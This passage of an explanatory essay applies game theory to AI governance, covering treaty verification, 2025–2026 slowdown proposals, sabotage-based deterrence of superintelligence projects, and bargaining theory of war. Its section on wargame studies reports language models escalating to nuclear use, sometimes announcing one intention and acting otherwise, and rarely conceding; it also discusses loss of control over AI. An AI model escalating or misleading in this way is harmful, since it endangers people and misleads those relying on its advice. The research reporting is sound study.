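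Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. If they have a probability *p* of catching a cheat in each round, a player with these payoffs does at least as well by keeping the agreement when *d* is at least 1/(1 + *p*). For example, inspectors who miss nine violations in ten can still deter a player whose *d* is above 0.91.

All of this assumes that the other parties can still punish a cheater after catching it. If one undetected breach wins permanently, as it might in a race to superintelligent AI, the cheater gets 5 in every round instead of the 3 it would get by being honest, so honesty is the worse choice however patient the party is.

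The argument can still hold if a party that breaks the agreement would be caught before it could win. If a secret project needs two years to succeed and inspectors need six months to find it, the other side has eighteen months to respond. The parties can therefore make an agreement more stable by slowing down a potential breach, for instance by limiting how many advanced chips anyone can hide, as well as by improving detection. Negotiators over nuclear programmes use a similar measure called "breakout time", which is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb.

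Punishment also has to be believable. Under the simple rule, a player who catches a cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so both players would gain by forgiving the breach and cooperating again. The threat therefore does little to deter a player who expects to be forgiven.

### What holds a treaty together

The economist Scott Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty nobody enforces can keep many countries as members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation.

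The ten countries from the start can illustrate this if a contribution to the safeguard is still worth 1 to each country but costs the contributor 3.5. With four members, each member gains 0.5. If one leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop and the country that left gets nothing. All four will therefore stay in. A fifth country would get 1.5 as a member but 4 outside, because the other four would carry on without it. The treaty settles at four members, and the ten countries together gain 26 out of a possible 65. If a contribution costs 8.5 instead, nine countries stay in, but even full cooperation would bring a total gain of only 15.

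A common remedy is a clause under which the treaty takes effect only when enough countries join. If the first of these treaties required all ten, any refusal would stop it from taking effect, so each country would do better to join and get 6.5 than to refuse and get nothing. But nine countries could still gain 5.5 each by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth may not believe that they would give up the treaty if it refused. The clause also covers only joining, so a country could join and then cheat.

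The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined several remedies. It took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals, had ratified it. Members stopped trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. From 1990, a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives much of the credit to the trade restrictions. The more countries joined, the more markets an outsider lost, so joining became the better choice once enough others had done it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

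Even the Montreal Protocol had a serious breach. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The breach took about six years to discover, but that was soon enough because nobody could gain a permanent advantage by making CFC-11.

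Climate agreements have fared worse. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving or by refusing a new target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each set its own target and imposing no penalty for missing it.

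The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem. Companies soon found substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, while the whole economy depended on fossil fuels. The protocol therefore doesn't show that trade restrictions would sustain a climate or AI treaty. If only two or three states can build the most capable AI systems, though, each knows that an agreement will fail without it, so each is less tempted to leave the work to others than it would be among two hundred states.

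### Experiments with a shared threshold

Fear of a common disaster might hold an agreement together without outside penalties. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) tested this with students in groups of six. Each student received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, and they knew which.

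| Probability of loss | Left after paying a fair share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% were reasonable, since the gamble was worth more than the money players would have kept by paying. The result at 90% is more worrying, because half the groups failed even though every member would have done far better if each had paid €2 a round.

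Everyone in these groups knew exactly how much the group had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), made that amount uncertain. Groups of ten students discussed a target and made pledges, then each student could contribute up to 20 chips, half worth €0.10 each and half worth €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed, but lost €15 if the group fell short of the required amount.

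When the threshold was 150 chips and everyone knew it, the group could reach it if each student contributed 15. A student who held back five of the expensive chips would save €5 and lose €15, so contributing was the best choice if the others contributed too. Most groups succeeded. Groups also did well when they knew the threshold but not the exact size of the loss.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Above 100, each additional chip reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. An expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the whole group, but the student who gave it gained only €0.15 from the reduced risk, or €0.20 with the small payment added. The uncertainty turned a game of trust into a Prisoner's Dilemma, and contributions fell so low that disaster was almost certain.

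Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it, so governments resemble the groups in the experiments that didn't know where the threshold was. If governments agreed only to "avoid dangerous AI", each would be tempted to go slightly further. A treaty could instead set a specific limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training, and penalize any government that exceeds it. Governments would then know what triggers the penalty, even without knowing where the danger begins. The experiments only suggest this approach, since the students in them risked a few euros and nobody could win by crossing the threshold first.

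### The AI proposals of 2025 and 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, calls for an "Off Switch" in its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). This would be the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. MIRI would eventually use it to stop frontier AI work until developers could justify resuming, possibly after decades. The draft treaty that followed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban research leading towards superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed such a limit, drawing on the treaties on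 nuclear and chemical weapons.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for less in July 2026, when they signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), the letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

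*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by the head of Anthropic, sets out three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

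Governments have moved more cautiously. Under the White House accord that six companies signed in September, each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check the controls, hires an outside auditor and reports to an independent committee of its board. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

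| Proposal or commitment | Whom it binds | What outsiders can check | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Nobody yet | The scale of training, and some research, once states sign | Nothing yet; members would make the banned research illegal |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amodei's plan | So far, companies that volunteer | Safety practices, if evaluators get enough access | Bad publicity |
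| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Whatever each company's auditor sees | Bad publicity |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments, which promise to talk and to warn | Very little | Some goodwill |

None of these five yet meets the condition for a self-enforcing agreement to slow down. Three don't ask anyone to slow down now, and no company or state would lose much by breaking its word.

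At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, so companies can choose who judges them and by what standard. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells this kind of assessment, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. According to the accord, turning its steps into law "may make sense" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

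Anthropic's commitment has given outsiders more to check. Six researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A state trying to inspect a rival's laboratories would meet far more resistance.

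In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would add penalties. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the law would let the government block models that fail independent tests, and it might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

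Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a wait of only 14 days per generation of models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations separated us from an AI that nobody could stop, these waits would delay it by 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by twelve to eighteen months. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay whether or not its rivals do.

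Such a delay might persuade rivals to slow down too if the race is a stag hunt, but not if it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI leaders that no laboratory can slow down alone. If that is true, the companies need a rule that binds all of them, but Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between competitors would raise legal difficulties without government support.

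The dialogue between the United States and China can do some good even without penalties. If an AI agent from one country accidentally attacks a hospital in the other, both governments gain when the first explains quickly, because the second might otherwise treat it as an act of war. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the two sides had not specified which incidents would count or what information they would share. Paul Triolo, an analyst interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

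By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the work was under way. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would be useful in a later treaty, since inspectors need to agree on what to look for. But a warning channel won't reveal a secret project, because a government hiding one won't report it.

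### The case against an agreement to slow down

The usual objection is that someone would cheat. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a few researchers could develop more efficient methods in secret. Barnett and Scher note that training the most advanced models now takes many thousands of specialised chips, which makes projects visible, but that this could change. If someone found a way to do the same work with a hundredth of the chips, a secret project might succeed before inspectors found it. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research into such methods to prevent this, but that ban is probably the hardest part to verify.

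Supporters can reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect, for the reasons given above. A state that learns of a violation early can resume its own work or cut off the supply of chips. It might even threaten an attack, though that has its own dangers. This reply is convincing as long as a breach takes years, but much less so if it takes weeks. So even someone who doesn't want to slow down yet has a reason to build the inspection system early, as both MIRI and the employees' letter recommend.

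Another objection is that a slowdown would keep the current leaders ahead. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate. Inside the industry, Karpf (2026) complains in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is proposing the pace of development while running the leading company.

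An unequal agreement is also harder to keep. Suppose that a slowdown gives the leader 4 and the laggard 1.5, with the other payoffs as before and cheating discovered after one round. The leader will keep the agreement if its discount factor is at least 0.25, but the laggard needs at least 0.875. If the leader gives 1.25 to the laggard, each gets 2.75 and needs a discount factor of only about 0.56. The leader still gets much more than the 1 it would get from a race.

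Side payments of this kind helped the Montreal Protocol. In an AI agreement, they could take the form of access to medical discoveries or to safe models, but they would be politically difficult. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and a leader who believes that has no reason to compensate a rival for stopping.

The last objection is that delay would harm people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He considers a complete pause both undesirable and infeasible. Barnett and Scher list delayed benefits among the drawbacks of a halt, and they accept a moderate risk that it would lock in bad conditions. A halt lasting decades might also require surveillance that is dangerous in itself.

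Scher and colleagues would reduce the loss by leaving existing, safe uses of AI alone, but new cures that depend on more capable systems would still come later. Suppose those cures would save 15 million lives a year. If we count only people alive today, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.2 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it causes. Someone who thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety research would remove a twentieth of that danger, should accept the delay because it lowers the risk by 0.5 points. If they put the chance at 1% instead, the same proportional benefit would lower the risk by only 0.05 points, so they should refuse the delay unless they also count the lives of future generations.

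## Deterring a dangerous act by threatening a response

A state that cannot get a rival to sign a treaty can still try to deter a dangerous act by threatening to retaliate, which requires no court. The threat works only if the rival knows which act will trigger retaliation, believes the state will follow through, and expects to avoid retaliation by refraining from the act.

Getting a rival to stop something it has already begun, which strategists call compellence, is harder than deterrence. *Credible commitments* explains that a deterrent threat can be passive, since the defender sets up a tripwire and leaves the next move to the rival. To compel a rival, a state usually has to set a deadline, act when it passes and check whether the rival has complied. *Credible commitments* also argues that in practice threats work better for deterring and promises work better for compelling.

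### When a threat prevents an act

Suppose a challenger is deciding whether to seize disputed territory. If it does, the defender can give in or retaliate with nuclear weapons, and retaliating would bring a nuclear reply.

| What happens | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The challenger seizes the territory and the defender gives in | 4 | −10 |
| The challenger seizes the territory and the defender retaliates | −100 | −100 |

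If the challenger thinks the defender will retaliate with probability *p*, seizing the territory is worth

4(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 4 − 104*p*.

This is negative when *p* is above 4/104, or about 3.8%. A ruinous threat can therefore work even if the target thinks the defender is probably bluffing.

The target must also expect to gain by complying. If it thinks the defender will attack anyway with probability *r*, holding back is worth −100*r*, and the threat works only if

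*p* > (4 + 100*r*)/104.

When *r* is 20%, *p* has to be above 23%. A government that talks about eventually destroying its rival weakens its own threats, because the rival has less to lose by acting.

But once the challenger has seized the territory, the defender would lose 10 by giving in and 100 by retaliating, so it gives in. A challenger that foresees this will seize the territory. In another Nash equilibrium, the defender plans to retaliate and the challenger holds back. The defender loses nothing by planning this because it never has to retaliate, but it would abandon the plan if the challenger seized the territory. Game theorists exclude such equilibria by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means that each player's plan must be its best choice at every point in the game, including points the players never reach.

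### Second-strike forces and the threat that leaves something to chance

Second-strike forces, such as missiles on submarines, can survive an attack and hit back, which removes a reason to strike first. Suppose both sides have vulnerable missiles, and a side loses 40 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first. Each side will then strike if it thinks the chance that the other is about to strike is above 40%, and knowing that the other reasons the same way makes both more nervous. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) calls this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If both sides have missiles that would survive, a side that strikes first also loses 100, so waiting is better unless an attack is certain.

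Even if its missiles survive an attack, a government whose cities are in ruins gains little by destroying someone else's. It might still retaliate out of anger, or because officers follow standing orders. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists, and outsiders can only guess what the orders are. In the example above, a 4% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, so this uncertainty may be enough to protect a country's own cities. It is harder to believe that a state would accept its own destruction to defend an ally, which is why the defence of Western Europe worried American strategists during the Cold War.

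Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state threatens to do something that might lead to nuclear war, such as putting its forces on alert or sending troops into a crisis zone, rather than to start one deliberately. The danger comes from accidents, third parties and what Schelling called "imperfection in the machinery of decision" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2017). History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his story of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can step closer to the edge, where a slip would pull both of them down, and the other may give in to make this stop.

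With the same payoffs, this solves the problem of credibility. Suppose the defender responds to the seizure with an alert that carries a 5% risk of war. The challenger can then withdraw, which returns both to 0, or stay and face another 5% risk. Staying is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2, so the challenger withdraws. The defender has a reason to order the alert because its expected payoff from doing so is −5, compared with −10 from giving in. A challenger that foresees this expects −5 from seizing the territory and holds back. The method works for any risk between about 4%, below which the challenger would stay, and 10%, above which the defender would rather give in.

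But the challenger can raise the risk too. If each side thinks the other will back down first, neither withdraws, and over ten rounds with a 5% risk of war in each, the total chance of war is about 40%.

### The price of relying on chance

A 1% chance of accidental nuclear war each year means about a 39% chance over fifty years, and a 0.1% chance each year means about a 5% chance.

Deterrence may also prevent wars, so the risk it creates has to be weighed against the lives it may save. Suppose, for illustration, that it prevents conventional wars between great powers that would otherwise have a 3% chance of breaking out each year and would kill 50 million people. If an accidental nuclear war would kill a billion, deterrence saves lives on average only if the yearly risk of such a war is below 0.15%. We can't tell from the 81 years since 1945 whether the risk is that low. The chance of getting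 this far without a nuclear war would have been 44% with a yearly risk of 1% and 89% with a yearly risk of 0.15%, so the lower risk makes the record only about twice as likely.

Some of the false alarms are well documented. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing and called off the alert within minutes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

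Historians disagree about how close this false alarm came to causing a war. Some think Petrov may have prevented one, since relations were very tense and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide. Sceptics reply that he had no power to launch anything, and that his superiors would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack. The 1979 alarm supports both views, because the warning system failed but the checks on it worked.

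There is a wider dispute about whether great wars ever begin because leaders lose control of events, as many people believe happened in July 1914. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* points out that Schelling's strategy depends on a strong possibility of inadvertent war. Putting forces on alert frightens a rival only if the rival believes the crisis could get out of hand. Unless the rival overestimates that risk, the alert can deter only by creating a real danger of a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

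### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from trying to dominate the world with superintelligent AI. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival about to succeed would sabotage the project, through anything from covert interference to physical attack. Each state would foresee this and not try.

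For the argument to hold, a state with superintelligent AI must be able to overpower its rivals, or be at risk of losing control of the AI and endangering everyone. Rivals must prefer attacking to letting either happen. They must also be able to find out about the project in time, and an attack must be able to stop it.

MAIM's threat is easier to believe than nuclear retaliation, because disabling a rival's AI project removes the danger, while destroying its cities after a defeat does not reverse the defeat. But sabotage has to work much more reliably. Suppose a state gains 10 from a successful bid for dominance and loses 2 by attempting one. If rivals stop the attempt with probability *x*, its expected value is 10(1 − *x*) − 2, so it remains attractive unless *x* is above 80%. Rivals who detect nine projects in ten, and stop eight in ten of those they detect, stop only 72%. If they also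 imposed a loss of 5 on any state whose project they stopped, the requirement would fall to 53%, but such a punishment is more likely than sabotage alone to start a war.

Critics have mostly attacked the premises about detection and sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts the proposal's description of the strategic situation, but argues that the red lines are unclear, that rivals could not monitor them, and that sabotage may not deny a state much progress. AI development is continuous, so there may be no single step that everyone recognises as a bid for dominance. If the line falls partway through existing work, the threat also becomes one of compellence.

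AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Treaty inspectors face the same difficulty. Spreading a project over several sites would also make it harder to stop. If the project can continue from any one of five sites, and each attack has an 80% chance of success, attackers would disable all five only about a third of the time.

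Mistaken attacks could also undermine deterrence. Suppose 5 of 100 large computing sites house forbidden projects, and spies identify 90% of those but wrongly suspect 10% of the others. On average, they would flag 4.5 forbidden projects and 9.5 innocent sites. If every flagged site were attacked, about two in three attacks would hit a state that had complied. States that expected this would have less reason to comply and more reason to hide everything they do.

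*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford) adds that it would be hard to tell who carried out an attack. A victim might retaliate against the wrong country, or treat the loss of a data centre as the start of a war. Wildeford also finds it unclear whether the proposal is a prediction of how states will behave or a recommendation. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites MAIM as one of the more dramatic claims about military AI, and contrasts it with more cautious work by writers such as Edward Geist.

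Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorses the idea, and that the right measures could make these threats more stable. These include telling rivals in advance how a state would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. This is a good answer to the objection that sabotage is dangerous, because unplanned sabotage could be worse. It is a weaker answer to the doubt that sabotage would work, since a state that expects to hide its project successfully has little reason to let anyone look inside. The measures also require rivals to cooperate, so MAIM depends on some of the same inspections as a treaty and can't simply replace one.

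### How language models behave in simulated crises

Governments are beginning to use language models for military analysis, so researchers have tested whether the models respond to threats as deterrence theory predicts. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and five colleagues had models run invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date. Concern about automated escalation is older than language models. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's HAI institute mentions a 2021 finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

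In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the number that ranked each option. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had chosen the original action.

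The games lasted 329 turns in total. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 games.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the program's accidents escalated a less extreme nuclear choice. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%.

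Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those at the tactical level or above. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The rules explain at least part of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that gave way to a threat therefore lost territory, so the game lacked one of the conditions for deterrence, that complying leaves the threatened side better off than defying. In some scenarios, the models were also told that hesitation meant destruction. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the game tied winning to aggression and forced players to make extreme jumps, and that news coverage was much more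 alarming than the results justified.

The 95% figure also needs care, because it may overstate actual nuclear use. The press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to threats, while Payne's paper applies it to tactical use. The paper counts any action ranked 450 or above as tactical use, and ranks a threat against major cities at 850. A model that made such a threat without firing anything would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons.

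An informal test suggests that the goal given to AI models strongly affects whether they use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026) had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. But each version had only a few runs, and the players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

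Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, offer another explanation, that models learn to escalate from the texts they are trained on. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and contains much less about how to accept a defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data, and it does not easily account for the restraint of League and Dawson's players.

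A much larger test also found less nuclear use than Payne did. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. When asked the same question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts.

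Even the language of a question can affect whether an AI model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two invented countries had nuclear weapons, and the rules made launching them the best move in every case. Some models still recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Simulated play can therefore show how a particular model behaves under particular rules, and which changes make it more aggressive. A defence ministry should want to know that a model that usually gives cautious advice may give reckless advice when it faces a deadline. But the games can't show how often real crises would escalate. Panda and Reddie add that the games provide data about models, not about the people who still make the decisions. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed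 states have said that humans will keep control over nuclear use, although a model could still influence which options those humans see.

### Signs that a deterrence plan is failing

A deterrence plan is likely to fail if the rival keeps taking small steps over the line without consequence. Each step leads the rival to believe that the threat is empty, and moving the line in response confirms that belief. The defender should then choose a line it is willing to enforce, even if that means tolerating more than it would like.

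If the rival hides its project or spreads it over more sites without slowing it down, it probably believes the threat but expects to avoid it. Better detection may help, while harsher threats would mainly give the rival more reason to hide. If the rival's officials instead start saying that an attack will come whatever they do, they no longer see any benefit in complying. They need a believable promise that complying will keep them safe.

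Governments may also shorten the time allowed for checking a warning, let commanders fire without asking permission, or place weapons where an enemy could destroy them quickly. These are bad signs because each makes a false alarm more dangerous, even if nobody has become more hostile. Repeated threats that bring only counter-threats are another bad sign, since a stronger threat will probably bring another counter-threat.

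If a rival doesn't attack, that is only weak evidence that a threat is working, because the rival may never have planned to attack. The evidence is stronger if the rival began preparing an attack and stopped after learning of the threat, especially if its own records show that the threat was the reason. Such records usually become available only decades later, so a government may have to decide whether to keep paying for a deterrent without knowing whether it has ever worked.

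## Why agents who would both lose from a conflict still end up in one

When deterrence fails, two states may fight a war that leaves both worse off than a compromise would have. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. If both sides know that fighting will destroy things they value, they have a reason to settle beforehand and keep those things.

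### The deals that beat fighting

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner would take the whole territory, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

If A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*ₐ for A and *c*ᵦ for B, this bargaining range runs from

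*p* − *c*ₐ to *p* + *c*ᵦ.

A change in military strength shifts the range of deals that both states prefer to war but does not eliminate it, and a more destructive war widens it. Even if each state expects to gain from a war, that does not fully explain why they fight, because a state might gain more from a deal.

The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that each can be treated as a single player. Fearon sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks such cases matter a great deal in practice.

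### Why bargaining fails anyway

Both sides may be too optimistic about winning. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 1 to each, and fighting would lose each side 0.1, whoever wins. If A puts its own chance of winning at 80% and B puts its own at 60%, A will refuse any share below 0.7 and B any share below 0.5. These minimums add up to 1.2, so no split of the territory satisfies both. The same is true whenever the two estimates add up to more than 120%. Estimates of 60% and 50% would still allow a deal, but the range of acceptable splits would be 0.1 wide, compared with 0.2 if the estimates added up to 100%.

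Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information would make the same estimate of how a war between them would go, so if they disagree, one of them must know something the other doesn't, such as that it has a secret weapon. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each also has a reason to bluff.

Suppose both agree that A has a 60% chance of winning, but only B knows whether the damage it would suffer in a war is 0.1 or 0.3. B will let A have up to 0.7 if the damage would be low and up to 0.9 if it would be high. A can make one final demand. B would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, while a demand for 0.9 gets A 0.9 if B's damage would be high and a war worth 0.5 to A if it would be low. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that the damage would be high, the larger demand is worth 0.82 on average, so A makes it and accepts a 20% risk of war. B can't prevent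 this by insisting that its damage would be low, because it would say the same if the damage would be high.

*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In this example, the same secrecy and motive to bluff lead to peace four times out of five, so they explain the risk of war but not why a particular war happened.

A deal can also fail because one side will have a reason to break it later. Suppose A and B share something worth 1 a year for two years, and the winner of a war in the first year would keep it for both. A has a 30% chance of winning now and a 90% chance next year, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to B and 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, so both would prefer a deal that gives B 1.4 over the two years and A 0.6. Even if B took everything this year, it would still need 0.4 next year.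 But by then A could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would leave B at most 0.2. B can therefore count on at most 1.2 from peace, which is less than the 1.3 it expects from war, so it attacks now. Fearon concludes that preventive wars result from this inability to make a binding promise, and not from the shift in power alone.

Fearon's remaining explanation is that some stakes can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War was set off by a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one of them could hold. Fearon finds this less convincing, because the winner can usually compensate the loser with money or with concessions on another issue. The parties can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

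*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a lottery of this kind for two countries that both trust the same war simulator. They run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. With the numbers from the first example, A expects 0.6 from the lottery instead of 0.5 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 instead of 0.3. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result and 0.5 by fighting. The lottery works only if both countries can commit to it, so indivisible stakes are dangerous mainly when promises are not binding.

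### Which causes would remain among very capable AI systems

Clifton considers private information and the inability to commit the most plausible causes of war between rational agents. AI could weaken both, because an AI system might be able to rewrite itself so that it can't break a promise, and to let others inspect how it makes decisions. But AI capabilities are hard to measure and can grow quickly, so rivals may disagree more about who would win, and the weaker system may expect to become the stronger one within months.

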